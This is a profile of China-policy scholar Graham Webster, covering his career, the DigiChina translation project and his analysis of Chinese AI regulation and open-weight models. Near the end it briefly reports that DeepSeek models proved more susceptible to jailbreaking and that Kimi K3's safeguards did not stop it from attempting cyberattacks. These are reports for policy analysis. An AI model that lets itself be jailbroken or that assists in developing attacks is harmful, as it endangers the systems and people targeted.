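# Graham Webster: his career, the DigiChina project and his views on AI policy in China and the United States

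## Who is Graham Webster, and how did he come to study Chinese technology policy?

Graham Webster studies Chinese technology policy and relations between the United States and China. He is a research scholar at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) and editor-in-chief of DigiChina, a project he co-founded that translates and explains Chinese technology policy. The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, The Washington Post and Bloomberg have quoted him, according to his CISAC biography, *Graham Webster*. People ask for his reading of events partly because he works from Chinese official texts in the original, and partly because from 2012 to 2017 he was responsible for a programme of unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese on security and economic questions.

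### Education and journalism

Webster earned a bachelor's degree in journalism and international studies at Northwestern University and a master's in East Asian studies at Harvard. He also took doctoral coursework in political science at the University of Washington, though his biographies list no doctorate. He studied languages at Tsinghua and Peking universities in Beijing, at Stanford, and at Kanda University of International Studies in Japan. The EastWest Institute, a think tank where he later worked in New York, listed his working languages in order of proficiency as English, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

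Webster began as a reporter. He wrote a blog from Beijing on technology and society for CNET News, a technology news site, and also wrote for The Boston Globe, the San Jose Mercury News and the political site Talking Points Memo. He also worked as an editor and organiser at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, and as a consultant in Beijing to the China programme of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. His biographies do not give dates for any of this early work. By the end of 2011 he was a public policy and communications officer at the EastWest Institute, and in 2013 he was teaching East Asian politics part-time at New York University.

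While at the institute he wrote *Cyber Cold War rhetoric haunts the US and China* (2011) for Al Jazeera English, and the website China-US Focus reposted its opening in January 2012. The article starts from Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), which disclosed that an attack from China had stolen some of the company's intellectual property and that at least twenty other large companies had also been targeted. Google said it would reconsider doing business in China. Webster discusses that dispute briefly and focuses on the talk of "cyberwar" and "cyber cold war" that had spread through American newspapers in the two years since.

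Webster's first objection to the phrase is that it is hard to know who the enemy is. Mutually assured destruction worked during the Cold War because each side would have known at once who had launched a nuclear attack. Online, an attack that seems to come from Delaware may have come from Denmark. Webster grants that investigators can sometimes identify a culprit from the software, patterns in the apparent origin of attacks, or programming mistakes. But many press accounts relied on anonymous sources who only suspected a link to the Chinese government, or on security contractors with a financial interest in alarm. He argues that even a correct attribution points to particular actors inside China, not the whole country, and that a series of espionage cases is not a war. The United States does not send its military when a bandit with friends in a foreign government robs an American firm. He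 wanted security staff to look for weak points in their own systems instead of watching for one foreign adversary.

The argument from attribution has held up least well. Webster's *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2018) mentions an American indictment of alleged Chinese military hackers, so prosecutors at least believed they could name individuals by then. The distinction between espionage and war still holds, because it does not depend on doubt about the culprit. Webster applied the same scepticism to his own country in a later Al Jazeera article, *Chinese cyberwar and the US 'myth of scheming'* (March 2013). He wrote that when an official complains to a journalist about foreign break-ins, readers should expect questions about that government's own hacking. About three months later, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence, began to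 release documents on American surveillance.

### Track 2 dialogues at Yale

Webster moved to Yale Law School in 2012 and was responsible for the US–China dialogues of its Paul Tsai China Center until 2017. His biographies describe most of these as Track 2 dialogues, which are structured meetings between countries attended by scholars and former officials, with no serving officials taking part in their official role. Track 1.5 dialogues also include serving officials. Webster worked on both kinds, covering "a wide range of security and economic issues", according to *Graham Webster*, a 2018 biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

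Little public information exists about these meetings. The biographies at Stanford, at the commission and in ChinaFile's *Graham Webster* do not name any individual dialogue, Chinese partner institution or participant. According to the same biographies, while at Yale he also co-taught seminars on contemporary China and on Chinese law and policy, led the center's programme on cyberspace in US–China relations, and spent time as a visiting scholar at China Foreign Affairs University in Beijing.

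*Probe Deep Differences to Make Real Progress on Cybersecurity*, published by China-US Focus in August 2013, during Webster's first full year in the job, explains what he thinks such talks are good for. It responds to observers who said the two countries disagreed so deeply about cybersecurity that dialogue was futile, and Webster concedes much of their premise. Most disputes between governments belong to one field, such as energy or the military, but cybersecurity concerns tools used in all of them. It covers government spying, commercial spying, the safety of power grids and air traffic control, and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for an attack. Negotiators seldom discussed the underlying disagreement about what the internet is for. American officials wanted an open, global network and had made promoting freedom online an explicit aim of foreign policy. Chinese officials valued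 the internet for economic growth and culture, censored it heavily, and held that Chinese law applies to it inside China.

Webster expected neither government to give way. His advice was that each side take the other's view as a real conviction: Americans could not shrug off claims of sovereignty, and Chinese representatives should not treat talk of a free internet as a bargaining tactic. With that settled, people could work on the interests the two countries shared. He named three:

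- Both countries' infrastructure was open to attack by third parties, which gave them reason to agree on norms against cybercrime and cyberterrorism.
- Both had reason to stop the subject from souring everything else. American complaints of commercial espionage weakened the US business lobby's support for good relations, and warnings in Congress against Chinese network equipment fed Chinese suspicions of protectionism.
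- Contact between the two militaries could help to prevent a misattributed attack from escalating during a confrontation.

Webster's claim for unofficial dialogue is therefore modest. Participants in Track 2 talks cannot commit their governments. He says the talks can provide "a foundation of understanding" on which officials might build, but he does not promise a swift resolution or cite a case in which such a meeting changed a policy. The only result he has described in public is what he told the commission in 2018, that he knew first-hand from bilateral dialogues that Snowden's disclosures had increased Chinese fears of depending on American technology. That is useful to an analyst, though outsiders have no transcript to check it against.

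### The South China Sea

Much of Webster's writing in these years was about maritime disputes, and it shows how he works with Chinese texts. In October 2015 the US Navy sailed within 12 nautical miles of an installation that China had built on Subi Reef in the South China Sea. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a feature generally has a 12-nautical-mile territorial sea only if it was above water at high tide before anyone built on it. It is widely agreed that Subi Reef was underwater at high tide before China built there.

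In *How China Maintains Strategic Ambiguity in the South China Sea*, Webster (2015) compared the Chinese wording of official statements before and after the voyage. In May a foreign ministry spokesperson, Hua Chunying, had warned against *qīnfàn* ("violation" or "infringement") of China's sovereignty. Earlier in October Hua had used the same word of China's "territorial sea", which is a legal term. If officials had repeated that language about Subi Reef, they would have made a claim that the convention does not support well. Webster thought the Navy had designed the voyage to find out whether they would. With one exception, the protests that followed avoided making that claim. They called the American action illegal without specifying exactly why, and left open whether the ship had violated Chinese sovereignty at all. Webster wrote that officials had "denied opponents specific grounds on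 which to argue".

The comparison shows what the statements left out. Webster inferred from the wording that officials had coordinated the omission, and he hedged this claim with "apparently". Other analysts took up his reading within days. *The Diminishing Returns of Ambiguity in the South China Sea* (2015) credited him with explaining the tactic effectively, but argued that it was losing its value because the Permanent Court of Arbitration had just accepted jurisdiction over a case in which the Philippines challenged several of China's claims.

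### Testimony to the US-China commission

After five years on the dialogues, Webster led Yale's programme on cyberspace and high technology, according to Lawfare's *Graham Webster*. He also helped to start DigiChina at New America, a think tank in Washington. He was working for both Yale and New America when he first testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, on 8 June 2018. Congress created the commission to advise it on the security effects of economic ties with China. The hearing was about what the United States could do about Chinese "market distortions". The commission's *Hearing on U.S. Tools to Address Chinese Market Distortions* lists trade lawyers and economists among the other witnesses. Commission staff had identified ten policy tools that China used to build up its own technology, and Webster concentrated on one of them, regulation.

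He told the commissioners that China's effort to depend less on foreign technology would not stop. Chinese media had for years called eight American companies, including Cisco, Intel and Microsoft, the "guardian warriors" because of their deep presence in the country's networks. Security-minded officials contrasted them with "secure and controllable" systems, a standard phrase for technology that the state considers safe and governable. Leaders acted partly out of fear, but they also wanted better-paid industries and rising living standards, which heavy industry and cheap manufacturing could no longer supply. Webster said that trying to stop the effort entirely would be "akin to fighting gravity", but that other countries could still influence its form.

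Much of the testimony is advice on how to read Chinese policy. Plans state ambitions, and their drafters know that events may overtake them, so analysts should spend more time on what companies and ministries achieve. Policy also depends on how laws are enforced and on informal arrangements between firms and regulators. The government is divided, most persistently between offices responsible for security and those responsible for growth.

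A dispute over Windows illustrates the last point. Microsoft and a Chinese company, China Electronics Technology Group, had developed an edition of Windows 10 for Chinese government customers. Days after China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017, Ni Guangnan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who had long argued for a Chinese operating system, called on government customers to stop buying it. He also called for a new review with access to the complete source code. Soon afterwards Wang Jun, a lead engineer at a testing centre that was likely to take part in such reviews, defended Microsoft's approach as "a positive and meaningful attempt". An American who had read only Ni's statement could easily have mistaken it for government policy.

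The law's vagueness was the larger problem for foreign companies. It placed special duties on operators of "critical information infrastructure", which included power, finance and transport. Draft rules added the news media, healthcare and cloud computing, and left regulators in each sector to define the category further. Companies could not tell whether the duties applied to them, and officials could use the uncertainty to help or hurt whomever they chose. Other governments share some of the system's aims, such as privacy and reliable networks, which Chinese regulators pursued alongside censorship and favours to domestic firms. Webster did not treat the whole system as a pretext for protectionism.

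He also argued that Chinese officials respond to what foreigners do. Europe's data protection law had shaped China's emerging rules on personal data, partly because Chinese officials wanted the two systems to be compatible. The US Commerce Department had recently had the opposite influence when it cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American components. Webster thought the decision confirmed to Chinese leaders that the United States was an unreliable supplier and that China must make such parts itself.

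A critic could use Webster's comparison to gravity to argue that if China will pursue independence whatever Washington does, cutting off a company adds little to China's resolve and may gain time. Webster only partly answered this in his testimony, arguing that outside pressure cannot end the effort but can harden it, especially once a plan has become a national symbol. He did not estimate how much the ZTE decision had changed Chinese behaviour, and it was too early to do so because the order was still under review.

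He recommended that the United States keep to the standards it demanded of China. It should bring complaints to the World Trade Organization where Chinese rules broke trade law, and stop defending tariffs with doubtful appeals to national security. It should be open about its reasons when reviewing Chinese investment, and never use prosecutions or sanctions as bargaining chips in trade talks. He urged Congress to spend more on basic research, and asked the government to "police practices, not peoples", since suspicion based on nationality is unjust and can distract from risks that come from elsewhere.

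The order against ZTE was an export control, a government limit on selling goods or technology abroad. Later arguments about export controls and AI chiefly concern those that the United States has imposed since October 2022 on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China. They also concern open-weight models, which are AI models that users can download and run on their own machines because the developer has released the trained parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A government can block a shipment of chips, but it has no comparable control over model files that are already online.

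## What is DigiChina, and how does it work?

DigiChina publishes English translations of Chinese laws, plans and speeches about technology, with commentary by people who study them. Webster explained its purpose in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's 2020 *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. People in Washington often told him that nobody could know what China was doing on technology because it was all secret. He agreed that the political system was "often opaque", but said that Chinese authorities publish a great deal and that anyone who reads Chinese can use it to learn what they are thinking and planning.

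### From New America to Stanford

DigiChina grew out of informal cooperation between people at universities, think tanks and consultancies who were all explaining Chinese rules to colleagues who could not read them. One was Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University in the Netherlands with a doctorate in law. RUSI's *Rogier Creemers* names him as a co-founder. Another early collaborator was Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group. In July 2017 Webster, Triolo and Creemers translated the draft rules on critical information infrastructure that Webster later discussed in his testimony to Congress's US–China commission. The translation first appeared on Creemers's blog, according to the note above DigiChina's *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations (Draft for Comment)* (2017).

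New America's Cybersecurity Initiative began hosting the project that year, with Webster as coordinating editor. Volunteers translated texts, and by mid-2018 twelve scholars from ten organisations had contributed, DigiChina reported when it received a $250,000 grant. The money came from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a joint fund of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. The fund's director, Tim Hwang, wrote in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy* that international discussion of the subject often took place "in a vacuum", without knowledge of what the Chinese government had published.

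On 6 June 2019, New America (2019) announced that it would run DigiChina jointly with Stanford's new Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance. Ian Wallace, who directed the Cybersecurity Initiative, said the project needed a university partner to reach its potential. The Ford Foundation then paid for two years of work and remains the major funder that DigiChina lists. The project gradually moved entirely to Stanford. New work appeared only on Stanford's site from March 2021, and the older work moved there that October, according to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021).

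Webster's biographies differ on where in Stanford he works. An older one at ChinaFile lists him at the Cyber Policy Center, where the university launched the programme in 2019. His current biography, from CISAC, lists the programme at CISAC instead, along with DigiChina and his posts as research scholar and editor-in-chief. The only other person on the masthead in DigiChina's *People* is Johanna Costigan, the editor-at-large. The project depends on outside contributors, and more than forty had taken part by 2020.

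### From a Chinese document to an English forum

The editors first choose a document. They have concentrated on cybersecurity law, data governance, AI and China's effort to rely less on foreign technology. Several of the documents were drafts on which Chinese regulators were inviting comments, including the April 2023 draft rules on generative AI. This lets foreign companies and officials read a rule while regulators can still change it.

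The next step is translation, which a second person usually checks. Triolo and Elsa Kania, a specialist then at the Center for a New American Security, translated the industry ministry's AI plan for 2018–2020, and Webster edited it, according to DigiChina's *Translation*. Some words have no settled English equivalent. *Ānquán* means both "safe" and "secure", so a Chinese call for *ānquán* AI can sound in English like a worry about accidents or about attackers. *Zìzhǔ* can mean "independent" or "indigenous". Webster flags such choices in footnotes, so readers can see where an argument about Chinese intentions depends on one translator's preference.

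The editors then add background that a Chinese official would already know. In 2018 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top group of leaders, held a study session on AI. DigiChina's *Translation* of the official account explained that outside experts lecture at such sessions, and that leaders also use the sessions to signal priorities to lower officials and build consensus. It identified the lecturer, Gao Wen, as a member of the committee advising on the national AI plan.

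Important documents often get a fourth step, the forum. Webster invites specialists to write a few paragraphs each and publishes their comments together, without trying to reconcile them.

### The 2017 AI plan

DigiChina published the first complete English version of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan twelve days after China's State Council, or cabinet, released the plan on 20 July 2017. *Full Translation* (2017) lists Creemers, Webster, Triolo and Kania as the translators. John Costello, a fellow at New America, commented on the draft. The translators took responsibility for any errors and asked readers to send corrections. They first called the plan "Next Generation", but Webster changed this to "New Generation" in October 2018 to match the project's other work.

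Governments and markets took notice of the ambition to reach a "world-leading level" by 2030, as DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* later recalled. Foreign observers had also emphasised what AI might do for China's military, Creemers wrote at the time. Both subjects are in the plan. It sets a target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry by 2030, up from 150 billion in 2020, and has a section on sharing technology between civilian and military users. But someone who read the whole text would also have found:

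- an admission that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and lagged in high-end chips, software and talent;
- a principle that the market should dominate, with companies choosing technical approaches and the government planning, guiding and regulating;
- a commitment to open-source sharing;
- instructions to study job losses in the near term and effects on social ethics in the long term, and to make developers accountable for the design of their systems;
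- a hope that AI would detect changes in the public's "group cognition" and psychology in time to maintain social stability.

The last item shows that the complete text was only partly more reassuring than the headlines. It called for using AI to help care for an ageing population and also to help the state watch people.

The translators published an analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), on the same day. Its three parts are signed separately and differ in emphasis. Creemers argued that the plan was "not a moonshot" because, unlike the Apollo programme, it lacked one clear objective. He saw it as a long list of wishes with little explanation of how to fulfil them except by spending money, and thought some phrases were there only to placate parts of the bureaucracy whose consent the drafters needed. He still thought it wrong to dismiss the plan, because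 officials had spent political capital on it and would put resources behind it. Kania took the ambition more literally and thought China might surpass the United States.

Triolo and Webster concluded that the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, had driven the plan and would gain a new office to carry it out. They doubted that ministries would lead the technology's development, since private companies had the data and could pay for talent. They also questioned what "leading in AI" could mean, since a company with the best language software for Chinese users might not be able to sell it to speakers of other languages.

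The translation reached readers outside universities. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reposted it and called the project "of great use to the China research community" in *In Their Own Words*. This is evidence of readership, but not of any effect on policy.

### Correcting common beliefs

By 2019 Webster was also using this reading to correct what English speakers believed about Chinese law. In *The Party in Cyberspace* (July 2019), an interview with Jordan Schneider for the podcast ChinaTalk, he said that if the government wanted to pressure Huawei, it would not need the particular legal provision that its access to such companies' data was believed to depend on. He also thought new rules on sending data abroad were clearly meant to protect Chinese people's data from abusive companies, criminals and careless security. Some believed the rules were a disguised attack on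 virtual private networks (VPNs), which people in China use to get around censorship. One could read them as a threat to VPNs, but other regulations already made VPNs legally doubtful, and a government that wanted to suppress them could do so directly.

His answer about Huawei does little to reassure anyone worried about the company. He corrects a mistake about the law by saying that the law matters less than people suppose. The same caution applies to DigiChina, which spends much of its time translating laws.

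Social credit is the name for a range of Chinese schemes that rate or penalise people and companies for untrustworthy conduct. He said that real abuses had become mixed up with exaggerated or imagined ones. Some of the real ones were in Xinjiang, in China's far west. He quoted a former colleague, Jeremy Daum, who liked to say that the Chinese government commits plenty of actual human rights offences and "we don't need to invent other ones".

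### From translation to longer analysis

In *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (August 2025), Webster told Justin Hendrix that translation had become "a little less important" in recent years, and that DigiChina now produced periodic reports on subjects such as cross-border data flows. DigiChina's newsletter archive reflects this shift, with a translation of the draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, a report on American and Chinese data barriers in March 2024 and an essay on China's data-export rules that October. Webster did not give Hendrix a reason, but one likely cause is that other organisations had begun to translate the same kinds of document. DigiChina's two AI forums, in 2023 and 2025, both relied on translations from elsewhere.

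The first concerned a possible AI law. The State Council had said in 2023 that it would work towards one, and that August a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a scholars' draft. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, led the translation, and DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) warns that the project's editors did not check it for accuracy. In his introduction to DigiChina's *Forum* on the draft, Webster cautioned readers against treating the draft as a preview of the law. Scholars had written a draft privacy law in 2005 at the request of a government office, but the effort stalled for years. Little of their text is visible in the privacy law that took effect in 2021.

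Five specialists commented on the draft. It relied mainly on a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a government permit, and two of them pointed out that everything would depend on what regulators put on the list. Mingli Shi doubted that a proposed National AI Office could end agencies' fights over jurisdiction unless lawmakers gave it real powers and limited those of existing agencies. Qiheng Chen noted that the draft made no separate provision for open-source models, whose developers might be researchers without the means to comply. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer, said that the privacy law already restricted automated decisions that harm individuals, but that to his knowledge nobody had enforced those provisions. A reader who had only an exact translation of such a rule could therefore misunderstand its effect.

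The second *Forum* followed a Politburo study session on AI that Xi Jinping, China's leader, chaired on 25 April 2025. Eight specialists disagreed about the official account of the session. Kristy Loke thought the government expected to compete by spreading AI through the economy rather than by racing to build artificial general intelligence. Triolo wrote that it was "game on for AI supremacy". Scott Singer thought Xi's mention of "unprecedented risks and challenges" was his most direct acknowledgement yet of concerns about AI safety. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou agreed that the word "unprecedented" was new, but thought Xi had amplified existing policy without changing its direction. Helen Toner was struck by how little had changed since 2018 and by the lack of any mention of large language models.

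They were all working from a summary by Xinhua, the state news agency, because the party did not publish the full speech. An omission from a summary is weak evidence of what leaders discussed, so Toner allowed that it might reflect only what they chose to tell outsiders. DigiChina still used the format in July 2026, for a *Forum* on Xi's speech to the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. Contributors had more to go on that time because Xi gave the speech in public.

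Officials sometimes publish nothing about a decision until they have acted on it. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, abruptly opened its first cybersecurity review, targeting the ride-hailing company DiDi. DiDi had raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock market two days earlier, according to DigiChina's preview of a report on the agency. Readers of the published rules could have known that China had a review system, but not that the regulator would choose DiDi or act that week.

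### *Beyond DeepSeek*

The project's longest recent work on AI relies much less on official texts. In December 2025 DigiChina and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence published *Beyond DeepSeek*, a study of Chinese open-weight language models by Caroline Meinhardt, Sabina Nong, Webster and two computer scientists, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Christopher Manning. The study looks beyond DeepSeek, whose R1 model had shocked investors in January 2025. It counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open models and profiles four model families.

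| Family | Developer | First release | Parameters | Main strengths | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba Cloud | April 2025 | 0.6 to 235 billion, in eight models | 119 languages; images and audio | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | Mathematics and step-by-step reasoning | MIT |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion active) | Coding and use of software tools | MIT, with attribution for very large commercial users |
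| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | July 2025 | 355 billion (32 billion active); smaller version 106 billion | Balanced general use | MIT |

"Active" parameters are those a model uses for each fragment of text. All four families include models with a "mixture of experts" design, which runs only part of the network at a time and so needs less computing power. The authors connect the design's popularity in China to the shortage of advanced chips under US export controls. The models' licences let almost anyone use, alter and redistribute them.

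The adoption figures come mainly from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of its downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and models from American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models, and 63% of the new adapted models on the site that month were based on Chinese models. Nobody has a complete count, because users can run a downloaded model on their own machines without reporting it.

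Meinhardt and colleagues compared performance using Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote. On 4 December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The leading closed American models were slightly ahead of the best Chinese ones. The gap between the open models was smaller than the count of 22 suggests. The top Chinese model led gpt-oss-120b by 74 points, which on the usual formula for such ratings means that voters would prefer it about three times in five. On a second index in the same table, which combines ten tests, only three of the listed Chinese models beat gpt-oss-120b. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game leaderboards and often report their own test results. They also expected the set of leading models to change within months, and by July 2026 Moonshot had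 released Kimi K3.

Triolo and Webster correctly predicted in 2017 that private companies would matter more than planners. According to the study, DeepSeek appears to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. The government educated engineers, funded research and encouraged openness, a policy that the study traces to the 2017 plan, with a link to DigiChina's translation. Their argument that language would confine Chinese products to China has been less accurate, since Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model.

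The paper draws several conclusions for policymakers. Good, cheap open models may reduce other countries' reliance on American companies, but customers who run them through a Chinese cloud provider become dependent on that provider and may expose their data to the Chinese state. Running a model locally greatly reduces the risk to data. Chinese censorship can also carry over into a model's answers, though users can remove much of it fairly easily. In US government tests cited in the paper, DeepSeek's models were on average twelve times as susceptible as comparable American ones to "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The paper favours working selectively with Chinese labs and regulators on such problems, for example on reporting incidents, without sharing sensitive technical knowledge.

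Above all, they want governments to gather better evidence before designing policies to compete with China. Download counts do not show who is using a model, for what purpose, or who controls the hardware it runs on. Finding this out requires engineers and people with local knowledge of the countries concerned, as well as people who read Chinese.

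## How does he read China's AI policy?

Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Webster disagreed with some foreign observers who took this as a decision to keep releasing open-weight models whatever the risk. His argument in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), an article for the website Tech Policy Press, began with Xi's wording.

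The phrase comes from the AI plan that DigiChina translated in 2017. Google researchers had only just published the paper that led to large language models, and the plan's drafters could not have known what would follow. They meant open-source development in general and the sharing of technical advances between industries. By 2026 the phrase also covered open weights, but Xi was repeating nine-year-old wording, so his use of it is weak evidence of a new decision.

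Xi also offered four "views" on the development of AI, the second of which called for awareness of risk and for "security and controllability". Webster recognised this as a version of Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. China's regulation on generative AI also commits the state to giving development and security equal emphasis. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "security" and "safety", and an English version that uses only one of them can make Xi seem to worry only about spies and hackers, or only about accidents. Xi ended by asking for better measures against "loss of control". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, has noted that "control" here means more than keeping an AI system from going rogue. Webster agreed, but thought the phrase would certainly include the disasters that AI safety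 researchers fear. He concluded that the government wanted both open models and control, and had not decided how to balance them.

A translation can also make a text sound more ambitious than it is. The usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI) translates literally as "general-purpose AI". Webster told Hendrix in August 2025 that the term distinguishes systems with many uses from specialised ones, and need not mean a machine that surpasses people at everything. An official who calls for it may only want language models that work in many industries. But the term can also refer to the larger ambition. Webster thought it well documented that the head of DeepSeek wants to build what he calls the "Everything Machine", while many other people in China simply find language models useful. He advised asking people what they mean, which is easier at a conference than when reading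 a Politburo statement.

### The rules already in force

Chinese regulation of AI rests on what Webster calls "the three laws": the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, and the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in 2021. They impose duties on people who run networks or handle data, and these duties cover AI systems that use the data. For example, a shop may not charge a customer more for a photography book because it knows the customer loves them.

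More specific rules followed. Those on "deep synthesis" deal with deepfakes and other deceptive media, and regulators added detailed requirements for generative AI after ChatGPT appeared. People who post AI-generated material must label it conspicuously. Platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, must keep the label attached as the material circulates and try to detect unlabelled AI-generated material. In 2025 the government made labelling the subject of its yearly "Clean and Bright" internet campaign, Webster told Hendrix.

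China's AI rules protect public safety and private rights in ways that other governments would recognise, but they also impose political censorship throughout. They stop chatbots from discussing the events of 1989 or insulting Xi, for example. Many Chinese technology laws ban harming the public good, in terms Webster considers so vague that content is illegal whenever officials decide it is. Companies use machine learning to find forbidden speech. He objects to the censorship but describes the regulatory system as coherent and already working.

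The privacy law has a similar limit. In autumn 2021, Webster said on *China Tackles its Tech Titans*, an episode of the Asia Matters podcast, that the law gave citizens no privacy from government surveillance, despite its European influence. In his view, China might soon protect people from companies better than the United States, which had no comparable law, but it would not protect them better from the state, because the authorities can obtain phone locations and watch messages on WeChat. He also firmly said that no national social credit score exists. Instead, agencies were agreeing to share lists of people and companies they had penalised, so that other agencies would take those penalties into account.

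He was unsure how well regulators could enforce the newer rules. He told Asia Matters that few officials at the Cyberspace Administration could evaluate a recommendation algorithm, so the agency would need far more resources, make examples of a few companies, or fail. A visible label is much easier to check than an algorithm, which may be one reason labelling suited a national campaign.

Webster returned to the subject in June 2026 in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a written exchange among six contributors. China had issued dozens of binding and non-binding documents on generative AI, while the United States had mostly relied on existing law. He argued that both governments were following their earlier approaches to the internet. He called the Chinese rules "thoughtfully structured" but said they mostly did not try to anticipate medium- or long-term effects. He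 had told Hendrix a year earlier that regulators were much more hands-off about future risks from the most advanced models. Even so, he thought other governments, including those with different aims, could learn from China which regulatory tools work.

Another contributor to the ChinaFile exchange described one such lever. A company in Hangzhou upgraded its software, told a quality-control supervisor that AI could now do much of his work, and dismissed him when he refused a lower-paid post. A court ruled the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. A third contributor wanted foreigners to look more closely at AI laws drafted by Chinese scholars. Webster's caution about such drafts in 2023 was based on the privacy draft of 2005. The contributor cited a later one, from 2019, which bears some similarity to the final law. Its lead author took part in the whole legislative process. A scholars'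 draft therefore seems a better guide to the final law when its authors go on to help write that law.

### The crackdown of 2020–22

Webster's article *China's Tech Turnaround* treats the Chinese government's restrictions on technology companies and its later investment in AI as part of "a long pattern of shifts" in how the government approaches technology, according to the summary The Wire China (2024) printed above the article. In late 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares, days before what would have been China's largest technology flotation. They then investigated DiDi, which eventually paid $1.2 billion in fines, and banned or froze much of online tutoring and mobile gaming. Foreign investors called this a crackdown. By 2024, the government was investing heavily in AI.

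He had given much of this reasoning to Asia Matters during the crackdown. Officials had worked on the new privacy law, on and off, for more than fifteen years, though people were counting it and the new data laws as part of the crackdown. The companies had always had heavy censorship duties, so their market had never been lawless, and barriers against foreign competitors had helped some of them, as Baidu's rise against Google showed. He put Ant and DiDi in a separate category because both had defied the authorities. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly attacked financial regulation. DiDi had reportedly ignored advice to delay its listing, and went ahead on the eve of the Communist Party's centenary.

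This explains the laws better than it explains the timing. Defiance may account for what happened to Ant and DiDi, but the tutoring companies had not defied anyone, and regulators shut down much of their industry anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a more cyclical pattern, with light regulation from 2017, a crackdown from 2020, a looser period of catching up from 2022, and a "crossroads" from early 2025. It attributes the changes mainly to the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy. When the economy needed growth, officials loosened their restrictions. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can build up its laws steadily and still vary how strictly it enforces them.

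Enforcement had begun to tighten again by June 2026. In *'Not a crackdown'*, a report for the South China Morning Post, Chen (2026) wrote that officials were acting against monopolies and price wars, and that observers thought a period of restraint had ended. The title shows how carefully people were avoiding comparison with 2021.

### Will Beijing restrict open-weight models?

In an August 2026 article, Webster asked why the Chinese government had not stopped companies from publishing their best models, though it plainly could. He began with what China gains from open release. DeepSeek's success showed that China was less far behind than many people, probably including many Chinese officials, had thought. Alibaba's Qwen models put Chinese technology into daily use abroad, which may win goodwill and bring customers to Chinese cloud services. Open release attracts investors and talent to start-ups,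 and it suits companies that lack the chips to serve many users while training their next model. Cheap open models also undercut American companies, whose government restricts China's supply of chips.

Webster then considered four hypotheses about what might outweigh these gains, drawing on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts. Many people expect the trigger to be dissent, with opponents of the party using an uncensored model to evade controls and organise a revolt, but he thought this unlikely. Anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience must use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts, so the state could probably trace them. The most capable models can require hardware worth millions of dollars, and discontent wide enough to overwhelm the police would threaten the party with or without AI. He also noted that developers train some political restraint into the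 models themselves. This is his weakest point, since he had told Hendrix in 2025 that the American company Perplexity was already trying to remove the censorship from DeepSeek's models.

He took cyberattacks more seriously. American and British government testers had found that leading Chinese models were well behind the best American ones at hacking, but that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. A future Chinese model might match Anthropic's Mythos, which found long-standing flaws in widely used software and was at first given only to organisations the company trusted. If anyone could download such a model, criminals or hostile states might use it to attack China. They might also cause a disaster elsewhere that the world would blame on China, as many people did with Covid.

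Webster therefore concluded that officials would curb open releases only when security risks they could not mitigate outweighed the economic and reputational benefits. He expected that point to come later than many people assumed. China was already very vulnerable to American hackers, so a better model would change the form of the danger more than its size. Anthropic had also found those flaws with a skilled team and enormous computing power. A better open model would create a new danger only if there were attackers who had the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and lacked only such a model. He did not know whether such attackers existed.

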